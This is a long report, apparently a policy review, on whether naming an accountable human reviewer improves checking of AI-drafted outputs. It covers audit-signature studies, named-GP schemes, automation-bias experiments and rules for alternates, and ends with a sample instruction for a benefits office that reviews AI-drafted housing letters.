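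Some practitioners welcome the proposal. Gupta (2026), who works on financial models, argues in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210* that reviewing a single message is "theater" when a model drafts ten thousand. Gupta wants firms to test the system against the rule's content standards before use and monitor its output afterwards. People would review high-risk messages, and firms would sample the rest. Mannello, a senior principal who supervises advertising, also opposes uniform prior review. ICFDT's *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* supports the change too and focuses on the qualifications of whoever prepares a text, though ICFDT discloses that it issues credentials. State regulators seem warier. Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reports that a coalition of them urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI and social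 media more closely.

Gupta is surely right that one principal can't read ten thousand messages properly. But someone still has to decide which messages are risky enough for a person to read, and if that threshold turns out to be wrong, an investigator will want to know who set it. The current rule on records also requires the name of whoever prepared or distributed an unapproved text. That could become awkward, because it isn't obvious whom a firm should name when a model wrote the text and software sent it.

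### Named owners and committees

A similar dispute concerns who should own an entire AI system. Kausar (2026), in *AI Governance Roles*, argues that every important system needs one accountable person, and that a committee, a department or a job title without a name is not enough. Many people can be responsible for parts of the work, but bank examiners ask who made the decision and who approved the exception. Kausar writes that if the bank names a committee, the examiners record a gap in its controls.

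Kausar gives the example of a credit committee that approves a lending model. Six departments have done their share, but none was assigned to check whether the model works for the groups of borrowers the bank will now lend to. The committee's approval hides this gap because everyone involved can point to a completed task.

Kausar's evidence comes mostly from advising financial institutions on AI governance. The scheme makes a different person accountable at each stage: a business sponsor when the bank approves the use, a data lead when it prepares the data, a model risk lead during development, a separate person for validation, and a business owner once the system is in use. An investigator would need to know at which stage a mistake happened to know whom to ask, and Kausar says that governance tends to break down at the handovers between stages.

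According to Noon, Britain's financial regulators consulted on creating a separate responsibility for AI, met opposition, and then confirmed that the senior manager accountable for a business area is also accountable for the AI used in it. The manager in charge of retail lending, for example, must be able to show that she took reasonable steps to oversee the lending system, and regulators can investigate and penalise her personally. The duty presumably passes to her successor without anyone rewriting the rule. Thompson would probably find this insufficient, since he thinks oversight requires new posts rather than additions to existing job descriptions.

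The London School of Innovation's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025) also recommends specific roles over committees. It advises organisations to decide who owns the business result, who owns data quality and who can pause the system. But it warns that the savings from AI disappear if a senior person has to sign off every output, and suggests investing in audit trails so that organisations can delegate the checking.

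According to Kausar, defenders of committees reply that an AI system is too much for one owner because it involves law, security, data and business all at once. They also argue that regulated firms deliberately divide oversight so that nobody has unchecked power. Kausar accepts that these systems need many kinds of expertise but denies that collaboration can replace accountability.

The argument about unchecked power is stronger. An owner whose bonus depends on launching a system has a reason to overlook its faults, and a committee might stop her. Gupta similarly wants the people who assess a system to be independent of those who use it. This risk is a good reason to give more than one person the power to refuse, but the minutes can still record how each person voted.

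## Does naming a person make the review better?

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing named with role-based review of AI outputs. The nearest evidence, which concerns company auditors, family doctors and people watching machines in laboratories, suggests that naming a reviewer does little by itself, especially when that person already had the duty or gets no extra time for it. People do seem to check more carefully when they expect someone to examine their own results, but an office can arrange that without naming a reviewer in advance.

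### What recent AI experiments have tested

Automation bias may depend partly on who has to answer for a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability, but cites only one source for this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI, mentions work on other influences, such as users' expertise, their understanding of AI and the explanations they get.

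*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) shows how hard it can be to review a model's output. The experiment compares people answering questions unaided with people who could see a model's top two answers. In one analysis of 122 items from a low-confidence subset, seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate on the 46 items it got right. On the 76 it got wrong, seeing the answers didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and people adopted the wrong answer more often than not. In another condition, people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer, and their accuracy stayed close to that of unaided people whether the model was right or wrong.

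These conditions differed in what people saw, so they don't show whether the benefits office should name Officer A. They do suggest changing the order of her work, so that she calculates Mr Hale's monthly income from his file before she opens the draft that refuses him. This would probably take longer than comparing the draft with the file.

In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources together with an AI agent and led half of them to expect that they would have to justify their strategy. That half shared more with the agent, but sharing resources with an AI agent is very different from catching its mistakes.

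### British auditors who had to sign

Auditing offers a better test, because governments have changed the rules on naming auditors and researchers can compare audits before and after. British law has required the *engagement partner*, the accounting firm partner who leads the audit, to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Quality could have risen for other reasons, so they also compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe over the same period. If British audits improved more than the others, the signature is a more likely explanation. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*.

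Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts. One sign is *discretionary accruals*. Accruals are income and costs recorded before the cash is received or paid, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model can't explain from the company's business. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers manipulated the profits and the auditor allowed it.

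Carcello and Li found smaller abnormal accruals after the signature rule. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, according to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later American study. The comparison with other countries generally supported the view that British audits had improved. Audit fees also rose significantly.

### American auditors whose names went on a form

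American regulators also considered requiring a signature but chose a weaker requirement. Since 31 January 2017, Rule 3211 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors, has required accounting firms to name the engagement partner on a separate form, filed within 35 days. The partner still signs the audit report only in the firm's name.

Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) studied the first year of this rule in *What's in a Name?* Chan Li is an author of both papers. They first compared companies with themselves a year earlier, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Discretionary accruals fell, as did the estimated risk of misstated accounts. Fees rose, and so did the likelihood of an incorrect opinion on a company's internal controls, which counts against the rule.

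They then added two control groups. The first was large companies that had already identified their partner in published material from annual shareholder meetings. Those partners had little anonymity to lose, so the rule should have affected them less. The second was companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect, which faced similar economic conditions but didn't have to name anyone.

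Most of the improvement disappeared in these comparisons. The rule had no significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings than good news. Fees rose by about 4 percent relative to the companies that had named their partners early, but not significantly relative to the other control group or a third group of British companies.

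A study can also find no effect because it is too small, so Cunningham and colleagues checked what range of effects would fit their data. In the comparison with early disclosers, the 95 percent confidence interval for discretionary accruals ran from -0.019 to 0.014, where a negative number means an improvement. They give Carcello and Li's British estimate as -0.041. The American rule may therefore have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as Carcello and Li found.

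Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose and delays fell in the first year of the same rule. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that paper compared audits only with those of the previous year, without a control group, so it couldn't separate the rule's effects from those of other changes.

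### Why the signature might have worked better

British partners sign the report that investors read, while an American partner's name goes on a form that few people are likely to look up. The American board argued in 2009 that "the act of signing itself" could make partners feel more accountable. But signing alone may not explain the difference between the British and American results. The Netherlands also introduced personal signatures, and Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found no substantial change in audit quality there.

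Another possibility is that American partners already felt accountable. They faced private lawsuits, personal sanctions from the board and their own firms' quality controls, and the big accounting firms told the board that naming the partner would add nothing. Cunningham and colleagues note that Britain, by contrast, doesn't allow class actions. If this explanation is right, naming reviewers helps most where they previously faced little scrutiny.

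The British result may also be partly due to timing. The signature rule took effect during a financial crisis, when profits and accruals were swinging sharply, and the crisis may have affected even well-matched companies abroad differently. The American study is stronger evidence on whether publishing a name is enough, because it compares companies within one country and uses several control groups, but it can't show whether a signature would have worked.

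Before either rule, every audit already had an engagement partner who led the work. The British rule only added that partner's personal signature, and the American rule only made the partner's name public. In the benefits office, this would be like printing A's name on letters she already reviewed. Neither study can show what happens when the office makes approving letters A's job instead of letting any caseworker do it.

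The higher fees are a further complication because they might pay for extra hours or for the partner's extra risk. If British partners did more work, some of the improvement came from the extra time, and the signature mattered only because it led someone to provide that time. The office can't charge Mr Hale more, and A still has six minutes for his letter.

A name might also make other people less careful. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market* offers a theory of how this could happen in an accounting firm. When partners share a reputation, each has a reason to monitor the others' audits. Once the public can attribute an audit to one partner, the others have less reason to monitor it. The net effect on quality is therefore uncertain, though higher fees, different incentives within the firm or monitoring by regulators could counter the problem. *Audit partner identification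 and audit quality* (Lee and Levine, 2020) also models the partner's incentives together with the firm's choice of internal quality control. In the office, the clerk and the software team might take less care because A's name is on the letter.

Naming A might make her too careful. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* lists higher costs and more conservative reporting among the possible side effects of naming partners. Accounting firms warned that named partners would seek unnecessary consultations to protect themselves. A could likewise send every doubtful letter to her manager, which would look diligent in the file but make claimants wait longer.

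### A named doctor for every patient over 75

In April 2014, England began requiring general practices to offer every patient aged 75 or over a named accountable family doctor (general practitioner, or GP). Unlike the audit rules, this rule gave the duty to one person in advance, so it is the closest match to naming A as the reviewer instead of leaving letters to whoever is free.

The requirement began everywhere at once, which left no obvious control group. But practices had to record when they assigned a named GP, and the age limit was strict. According to the Health Foundation, these two features allowed its analysts to evaluate the policy with a *regression discontinuity* study, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The two groups should be much alike except that the rule applies to only one of them. If an outcome jumps at the cut-off instead of changing smoothly,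 the rule is probably the reason.

*Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners* (Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, 2016) applied this method to the records of 255,469 patients at 200 practices. In its first nine months, the policy did not improve continuity of care, which broadly means seeing the same doctor each time, or change how patients used their practices. Referrals, blood pressure tests and a common diabetes test showed no significant change. Patients just over 75 had 0.05 fewer cholesterol tests per person, but a further check indicated that this difference predated the policy.

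The Department of Health objected that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear, as the doctors' magazine Pulse reported. That was a fair point in 2016, but *The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* has since covered the years from 2012 to 2016 and also found no improvement. Continuity fell by about 6.5 percent on average, and by similar amounts among patients aged 75 and over and those aged 65 to 74. Emergency hospital admissions rose in both groups, and more among the older patients.

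The longer study treats the younger patients as ineligible for a named GP throughout, but the Department told Pulse that all patients had been entitled to one since April 2015. If many of the younger patients got one, the last year of the comparison was a weak test. Still, neither study found the improvement the policy was supposed to produce.

The most likely reason is that writing a doctor's name in a patient's record does not free any appointments with that doctor. A patient with a chest infection on Thursday sees whoever is free that day. The benefits office could make a similar mistake by naming A in its instructions while its software keeps offering each letter to the next free caseworker. It could prevent this more easily than a medical practice can, by sending A's letters only to A and giving her enough time to read them.

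The GP studies are only a partial guide to reviewing AI outputs, because they measured appointments, tests and hospital admissions. They did not measure whether a named doctor was better at spotting a colleague's wrong diagnosis, which would be closer to A spotting a wrong refusal.

### Two people watching the same machine

Laboratory experiments can measure missed errors directly. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) had people do several tasks at once, including cross-checking an automated system for failures. Some worked alone, and others were told that a partner shared the monitoring. In half of the shared conditions, people were told that only the team's performance would count, and in the rest they expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

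People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer failures, an effect psychologists call *social loafing*. Two such people together did no better than one person alone. When people who shared the task expected individual feedback, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and two together did better than one.

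Suppose a lone monitor catches 80 of 100 failures, and loafing makes each member of a pair catch 25 percent fewer, or 60. If their misses are unrelated, the pair would still catch 84, because both would miss the same failure only 16 times. If they tend to miss the same difficult failures, they would catch fewer than 84, possibly no more than the lone monitor.

The experiment varied whether people shared the task and whether they expected someone to assess them individually. It applies most directly to an office that has a second reviewer check every letter. It applies less directly to an open role, because a caseworker who opens a letter from the shared queue usually reads it alone. Cymek restored people's effort without making either partner solely responsible. An office could do much the same under a recorded role by telling caseworkers that it will check a sample of their letters and discuss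 the results with each of them.

*Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* describes an experiment of the same design with 46 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants monitored a process while doing two other jobs, so they had little attention to spare. A caseworker reading one letter at a time has fewer distractions, so the loss might be smaller for her.

### Feeling responsible and still missing the defect

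The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone, while the others checked boards that a robot had supposedly already marked and corrected its mistakes. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track where people looked and for how long.

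The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but it missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The two groups still uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it, and reported similar levels of effort and responsibility.

Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students looked without fully taking in what they saw. If they are right, a sense of responsibility may not be enough, and the office may not be able to recognise a poor review from its records. A log of seconds per decision, like the one in the Colorado trial, would have shown nothing wrong.

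The result is statistically fragile, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the robot made people perform worse. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The robot also only pretended to inspect the boards, and the participants were students earning course credits, who had little at stake. The study varied whether a reliable machine had gone first, which is also A's situation when she opens a draft, but it did not vary whether anyone was named or held accountable.

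The machine's reliability may matter. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier research found no loafing behind a moderately reliable partner, and that people may work harder to make up for a poor one. The robot caught almost 95 percent of the defects over the session. In the imaginary office, 95 percent of the drafts have no serious error, so A may well come to trust them.

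A much older experiment found a larger effect. Skitka reports in *Automation* that 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events. Of six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the gauges contradicted the aid and the researchers had told students that the gauges were always right. Each student worked alone, so it was clear whose task it was.

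The aid still raised the overall rate of correct responses from about 84 in 100 to about 89, so an office that abandoned its drafting system because of automation bias might make more mistakes. Naming A might not fix the bias, since these students were in sole charge and still missed the events.

### Expecting someone to ask questions

In other experiments, researchers have told people that they will be accountable and then counted their errors. In 2017, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported on 52 undergraduates who identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an automated aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers had made accountable.

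That is encouraging for an office whose AI system is unreliable, but people get far more reminders to check an aid that fails two times in five than a drafting system that fails one time in twenty. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins also cites 2000 work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds "surprisingly little research" on how accountability fits into work with modern technology.

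Professionals may respond differently from students. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a study in which trained pilots flew simulated flights in airline-style cockpits, with chances to make automation-related errors. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Whether a pilot reported feeling accountable did seem to matter, whichever group the researchers had put them in.

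The researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability at random, so this finding may simply reflect that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. Making a careless pilot feel accountable might change nothing. But imposing accountability on pilots did not help, which should worry an office that expects an email saying "you are now the named reviewer" to improve A's work. The pilots, like the American audit partners, may already have felt about as accountable as they ever would.

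### Separating the name from time and authority

When an office names A, it usually changes several things at once. She knows beforehand that she is responsible for the letters, she expects questions about them, and she may get protected time and the power to stop a letter. If her reviews improve, any of these could be the reason. In the audit studies, the effect of the signature can't be separated from the effect of any extra work the higher fees paid for, and the GP policy changed the naming without guaranteeing protected time. None of these studies varied whether the reviewer could reject the output.

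Authority surely matters for some errors, since A can't stop a wrong refusal if she has no power to hold the letter. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires competent people with authority but doesn't require their names, which looks like a sensible order of priorities on the present evidence.

The office could test the effect of naming a reviewer by alternating each week between a shared queue that records who approved each letter and a rota that assigns each letter to a caseworker in advance. Under both arrangements, it could randomly give some letters six minutes of review and others nine. Everyone would have the same power to stop a letter and would expect the same checks on their work.

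At 120 letters a day and a 5 percent error rate, the office gets 6 faulty drafts a day. Suppose caseworkers catch 70 percent of them from the shared queue and naming a reviewer raises this to 80 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, by a standard calculation, the office would need about 290 faulty drafts under each arrangement, or 580 in total, which would take 97 working days. To find out whether naming helps more when the reviewer has nine minutes, it would need roughly four times as many faulty drafts, assuming the extra benefit is also ten percentage points.

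Even these figures are optimistic, because one caseworker's letters are not independent of each other and ten caseworkers is a small sample, so several offices would have to take part. They would also need someone to reread the letters before release, to count the missed errors and to make sure no claimant loses housing support because of the experiment.

The count should include drafts that nobody opened, because a study that scored only signed letters would miss any benefit a rota has in keeping drafts from waiting unreviewed.

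## How are alternates appointed, and what happens when the reviewer is away?

If the benefits office names Officer A as its reviewer, it has to decide beforehand whether someone else may sign letters while she is away or claimants must wait until she returns. The AI rules compared earlier contain almost nothing about this. But regulators of power stations, dangerous germs, medicines and banks have detailed rules for stand-ins, and the benefits office can borrow most of what it needs from them.

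### What an alternate can do that other helpers can't

If A is ill on the Tuesday when the system drafts Mr Hale's letter, B can sign it as her alternate. The clerk who checks income figures as A's delegate can't sign the letter, and A isn't there to use the figures the clerk has checked.

The US Acid Rain Program, which limits pollution from power stations, separates these two positions. Each station has a *designated representative*, who makes its submissions to the government. The eCFR's *Delegation by designated representative and alternate designated representative* allows the representative to have named agents file documents electronically, but requires the representative to list the types of document each agent may file. Every such filing counts as the representative's own. An alternate representative has much wider powers and can also appoint agents.

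Requiring a second reviewer increases the delays caused by absences. If both A and B must check every letter, letters are held up whenever either of them is away. If each is away 30 days a year and their absences are independent, at least one is away on 56.4 days a year on average, which holds up 6,768 letters, compared with 3,600 when A is the only reviewer. An office that adds a second reviewer for safety therefore needs alternates for both.

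Ten qualified caseworkers in a pool are almost never all away at once, but on any given day none of them has to open Mr Hale's letter. The office can fix this by ranking some of them, with B first and C next, which makes them alternates.

Organisations use these words loosely. For example, the EU's guide for medicine manufacturers describes duties as "delegated" when a deputy takes them over. A stand-in's title may not show whether she can approve an output herself, so anyone reading such a policy should check.

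### How much B helps

With B as alternate, the office lacks an authorised reviewer only when both officers are away. Each is away on 30 of 250 working days, or 12 percent. If their absences are independent, both are away on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 percent of days. That leaves 432 letters over 3.6 days a year without an authorised reviewer, compared with 3,600 letters without B. A third officer with the same absence rate would reduce this to about 52 letters over less than half a day.

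The real figure is probably higher because people tend to be away at the same times. Suppose A and B each take half of their 30 days during the same 25 working days around Christmas, Easter and the summer holidays. Even if they choose those days at random, they will both be away on 9 of the 25, plus about one more day during the rest of the year. That makes 10 days and 1,200 letters, almost three times the first estimate.

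Adding Officer C helps less if C takes the same holidays as the other two. With three officers on this pattern, the office still has nobody available on 5.5 days a year, which affects about 656 letters.

A leave calendar helps more, and it doesn't require a third officer. Suppose 25 of each officer's 30 days away are planned leave and 5 are illness, and the manager never lets A and B book the same day off. The office then lacks a reviewer only when one officer is ill during the other's leave, or when both are ill. If illness occurs at random, that is about 1.2 days a year, affecting 145 letters.

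A and B work in the same room, however, so their sick days aren't entirely independent. If both have flu on the same two of their five sick days, the total rises to about 2.7 days. An alternate who works in another building is therefore a little safer.

All these figures concern authority. Whether B can get through 120 letters by herself when A is away is a separate problem.

### One alternate who can bind a power station

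According to the eCFR's *Authorization and responsibilities of the designated representative*, each power station in the Acid Rain Program must have "one and only one" representative. It may usually name only one alternate as well. (Some companies with subsidiaries in different states may name two if the stations share a plan for averaging their nitrogen oxide emissions.)

Under the rule, as published on FindLaw, anything the alternate does, submits or fails to do counts as the representative's own act. The representative's acts legally bind the station's owners and operators, so the alternate's acts bind them too, including a bad filing made while the representative is away.

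The owners send the government a certificate with the names, contact details and signatures of the representative and the alternate, each of whom states that they have all the authority they need. J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance materials, reproduces the requirements. The government relies on this certificate until it receives a new one. The owners must also agree on a procedure for authorising the alternate to act, but officials have no duty to examine that agreement, so they can accept the alternate's filing without checking whether the representative was away.

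Both people can therefore act at once. If their actions conflict and the head of the agency considers them concurrent, the representative's action prevails. That rule can work for filings that officials can compare, but it suits letters less well. Suppose A puts Mr Hale's refusal on hold at 2:05 to ask about the back wages, and B approves it at 2:10. The conflict may go unnoticed until after the evening post has gone.

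Letting a hold override an approval would be safer, no matter which officer placed it. An unnecessary hold usually delays Mr Hale by a day or two, while a wrong approval could make him lose his home. The office would still have to watch how long holds last, because delaying a payment can also harm a claimant.

The benefits office should also be careful about copying the idea that B's acts count as A's. B needs A's authority, but she should sign in her own name, with a note that she was acting for A. If the software stores A's name on every letter that B approves, the auditor will question A about letters A never saw, and B's usual mistakes will appear to be A's. The American rule on drug records would also require B's own name.

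The Acid Rain rules also require whoever signs a submission to certify that they have personally examined it and are familiar with its contents. This applies to the alternate because most references to the representative in the rules include the alternate.

### A stand-in who can do the job

Laboratories that hold Ebola virus, ricin or other dangerous agents must name a *Responsible Official* to make sure they follow the safety and security rules. Under the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government must approve this person after a security check. The laboratory may name one or more alternates to act in the official's absence, and they must then have "the authority and control" to ensure compliance.

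The regulation doesn't repeat all of the official's requirements for the alternate, but in practice the standard is nearly the same. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes an alternate whom the laboratory has appointed and the program has approved before the absence begins. The program allows only one Responsible Official at a time, so the alternate takes over the position rather than sharing it.

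Inspectors have found alternates who couldn't do this, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Guidance for New Responsible Officials* (2021) gives examples. In one, the official and the alternate admitted that they had sometimes both been out of town, which left nobody to respond to an accident. In others, the alternate lacked the authority to act for the laboratory, or couldn't open its current safety and security plans. The benefits office could easily make the last mistake by naming B and forgetting to give her access to the housing queue or Mr Hale's file.

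Such failures may be uncommon. The program lists 39 failings by Responsible Officials that inspectors recorded between July 2019 and May 2020, and none concerned alternates or the official's presence. More than half were about annual inspections. But an inspector who visits on an ordinary day is unlikely to see what happens when the official is away.

Whether a reviewer counts as away depends on the work. A Responsible Official has to be present at the laboratory and able to respond to accidents in good time, so she is away when she is at a conference, even if her phone is on. A reviewer who checks letters can work from home if she has the files, but she is away if she spends the day in a training course with her laptop closed, even if the course is in the office building.

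The program won't approve someone as the official at two laboratories, but the same person can be an alternate at several if she can meet the requirements whenever she steps in. Sharing an alternate this way requires fewer alternates, but she may be unable to cover for both officials if two fall ill on the same morning. B would have the same problem if she were also the alternate for the officer who reviews parking appeals.

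The EU's rules for medicines are closer to the benefits office because they require sign-off on individual products. A *Qualified Person* must certify each batch before the manufacturer releases it. Under the European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2013), people in responsible positions can generally delegate their duties to designated deputies with satisfactory qualifications, but a Qualified Person can delegate only to another Qualified Person.

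The guide also requires Qualified Persons to be "permanently and continuously" at the manufacturer's disposal, which one person cannot do alone. A manufacturer must have at least one. If it has only one and she is unexpectedly absent, she has nobody to hand over to, and the manufacturer's batches presumably have to wait.

The stricter standard is right for refusals of housing support, so the instruction should require B to have passed the same course as A. Seniority alone should not qualify A's manager as the alternate, because a manager who last opened a housing file six years ago may not know how the rules treat back wages.

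B also needs to be as independent as A. The medicines guide requires the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other, and a factory would undermine this by letting the head of production stand in for the head of quality control. For the same reason, the head of digital services, who owns the drafting system, would be a poor alternate for A.

### Temporary cover that runs out

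British banks and insurers normally need a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior management job. The *12-week rule* lets someone without approval cover for an absent senior manager if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until this year, the cover could last no more than 12 weeks in any 12 months. In that time, the firm had to find a permanent candidate and apply for approval, and the regulator had to decide.

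The 84-day schedule was tight. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026) gives a median of 62 days for decisions on senior managers between December 2024 and February 2025. A firm whose application took that long would have had only 22 days to choose a candidate and complete the forms.

Since 24 April 2026, the firm has had 12 weeks to submit a complete application, and the regulators then have up to three months to decide, so temporary cover could last nearly six months in a slow case. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, has also become faster, taking a median of 28 days last winter. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) also covers the 12-week rule.

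Several firms wanted 24 to 26 weeks to recruit someone, and smaller firms in particular found recruitment slow. The Prudential Regulation Authority refused because it feared that firms would come to treat long temporary cover as normal and stop planning for succession. It considers 12 weeks enough to find at least an interim candidate. The rule covers a sudden resignation through illness but not vacancies that a firm could have anticipated. After the consultation, the authority added an example for managers who leave because of poor performance or are put on paid leave before they join a competitor.

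The reform also applies the conduct rules for senior managers to these stand-ins. Six of the eight respondents who commented were broadly in favour. One said it was unreasonable to judge an interim manager by the same standard as a permanent one. The authority replied that it already considers how long someone has been in the job when it judges whether they took reasonable steps.

Three respondents argued that if stand-ins have to meet the standard, firms should also be able to give them the formal responsibilities that the rules reserve for senior managers. They have a point, since it is awkward to hold someone to the standards of a job she only partly holds. The benefits office can avoid this problem by giving B everything she needs to review letters on the days she has to.

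The office should adopt a shorter version of the deadline. It sends 7,200 letters in 12 weeks, and it can surely train a caseworker faster than a bank can recruit a finance director. Limiting B's cover to four weeks would give the manager a reason to appoint A's successor promptly.

### A decision that waits

At the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, only the chief information officer may approve or refuse a use of generative AI. Under the department's manual, revised in March 2026, a designee may stand in for the officer to monitor risks, choose security controls and audit compliance at least every two years.

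The manual's list of duties includes nobody who can approve a use while the officer is on holiday. It does require the department's information security officer to make sure that every use has approval before it begins. A new use therefore has to wait. (If the post were vacant, an acting chief information officer could presumably decide, because the power belongs to the post.)

This is sensible if waiting does little harm. A prison department can usually manage for two weeks without a new chatbot, and a hurried approval could affect thousands of later outputs. But a claimant who needs to pay her rent on Friday can't wait that long. The benefits office could use both approaches by letting B approve letters while A is away, but not letting B change A's checklist or accept a new version of the drafting system.

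### Writing the instruction

The hardest part to write is the trigger, the event that gives B authority. If A has to hand over her work herself, the arrangement fails when she is suddenly taken ill. But if B can take over whenever she thinks A is too slow, staff no longer know who is responsible for a letter. The trigger should be something others can observe without A's help, such as an entry in the leave calendar or a queue that nobody has opened by ten o'clock.

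B also has to know about her appointment. When someone appoints a "trusted deputy" for registration in the EU's database of side effects from medicines, the European Medicines Agency asks that person for a letter and a delegation form, and the deputy for identification and a signed declaration. An office doesn't need B's identification, but it should have her signature so that she can't later claim nobody told her.

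Outsiders may also need to know when the signatory changes. According to BASG's *FAQ*, Austrian law requires a medicine manufacturer to report a change of Qualified Person to the regulator in advance, or without undue delay if the change was unforeseen. In the benefits office, the clerks and the post room most need to know who may sign that day, because they could otherwise accept a signature from someone without authority.

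The instruction could be quite short:

> **Review of housing letters**
>
> 1. Officer A reviews every housing letter that the AI system drafts. No letter may go out without her approval or that of an alternate.
> 2. Officer B is the first alternate and Officer C the second. All three have passed this year's housing course and can open the queue and the case files.
> 3. B takes over when A is on leave, when A or the team manager reports that A can't work, or when A has not opened the queue by 10:00. C takes over from B in the same way.
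> 4. The cover ends when A returns and takes back the queue. It may not last longer than 20 working days unless the head of housing extends it in writing.
> 5. Only the officer on duty may approve letters. Any of the three may put a letter on hold. The officer on duty may lift a hold only after she has read the reason for it and recorded her answer.
> 6. Each officer signs in her own name. B and C add "acting for A".
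> 7. B and C may not change the review checklist or accept a new version of the AI system.
> 8. If all three are away, letters wait. The emergency rule is the only exception.
> 9. The queue shows who is on duty. The team manager tells the clerks, the post room and the complaints team about any change to this instruction on the same day.
>
> *Valid until 30 June 2027. Signed by Officers A, B and C and the head of housing.*

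The expiry date is there because people forget about such documents. Without one, if B moved to another department, the office might not notice until A was ill. Security approvals for people who work with dangerous germs last at most three years, perhaps for the same reason, though three years would be too long for housing rules that change annually.

### When A goes on leave

Planned leave should cause no delay. The team manager checks that B, the alternate, isn't away in the same week, and the queue of letters switches to B on the first morning of leave, so no letter needs to go out under an emergency rule.

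The main risk is on A's last afternoon. If she has put six letters on hold while she waits for answers from employers, B needs to know what A asked and whom. Otherwise B will either ask again or leave the letters alone, assuming A is handling them. A should spend her last half-hour on these letters rather than on new drafts.

### When A is suddenly ill

If A calls in sick at eight, the manager can switch the queue to B before B starts work. If nobody hears from A, the letters wait until 10:00 and then pass to B. This two-hour delay is harmless when letters leave with the evening post. An office that released outputs every few minutes would need to pass them to the alternate sooner or have several reviewers on duty at once.

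Suppose that A, B and C all have flu, and bailiffs will evict a claimant tomorrow morning unless she can show that the city will pay her rent. For such cases, the *emergency rule* could let the team manager check the claimant's identity and the amount, then release a letter that grants support and warns that the office will review the decision. The first of the three officers to return would then review it before doing anything else.

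The rule should not let the manager release a refusal, because a hurried refusal can leave someone homeless. If a hurried award is wrong, the city loses some money. The claimant is also at risk, because the city may ask for the money back after she has spent it.

The office should also count how often the manager uses the rule. Once a year means the arrangement is working, but if it happens every other week, the office needs another alternate, and the manager has become an unofficial reviewer without the training. The Prudential Regulation Authority's worry about temporary cover becoming normal also applies here.

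### When A leaves for good

If A gives a month's notice, the office should use that time to train her successor rather than rely on B. If she leaves without notice, the next letters go to B, who can cover for up to 20 working days.

Letters that A has already approved remain valid. Similarly, under the Acid Rain Program, everything a former representative did still binds the new one. The office should close A's account on the day she leaves so that nobody can use it to approve letters. It should keep her name in the files because the auditor may have questions about her letters for years.

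The rule is stricter for laboratories that hold dangerous germs. They must notify the government immediately when they lose their Responsible Official. They may keep or use the germs only if they appoint a replacement who has passed the security check and meets the requirements, and an already approved alternate is an obvious candidate.

The benefits office may well choose B as A's successor too. It then has to remember that B is no longer an alternate. Unless C moves up and someone replaces her as second alternate, the office has less cover than it thinks.

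### When a review is half finished

Suppose A has checked Mr Hale's address and rent, but not his income, when she goes home with a migraine. The letter passes to B, who should start the review again, because she can't tell from an open file what A has checked and a full review takes only six minutes. Even if A had ten letters open, B could review them all within an hour.

Many systems lock a file while someone is working on it, so a letter that A left open could stay locked under her name and invisible to B. The lock needs to end when B takes over.

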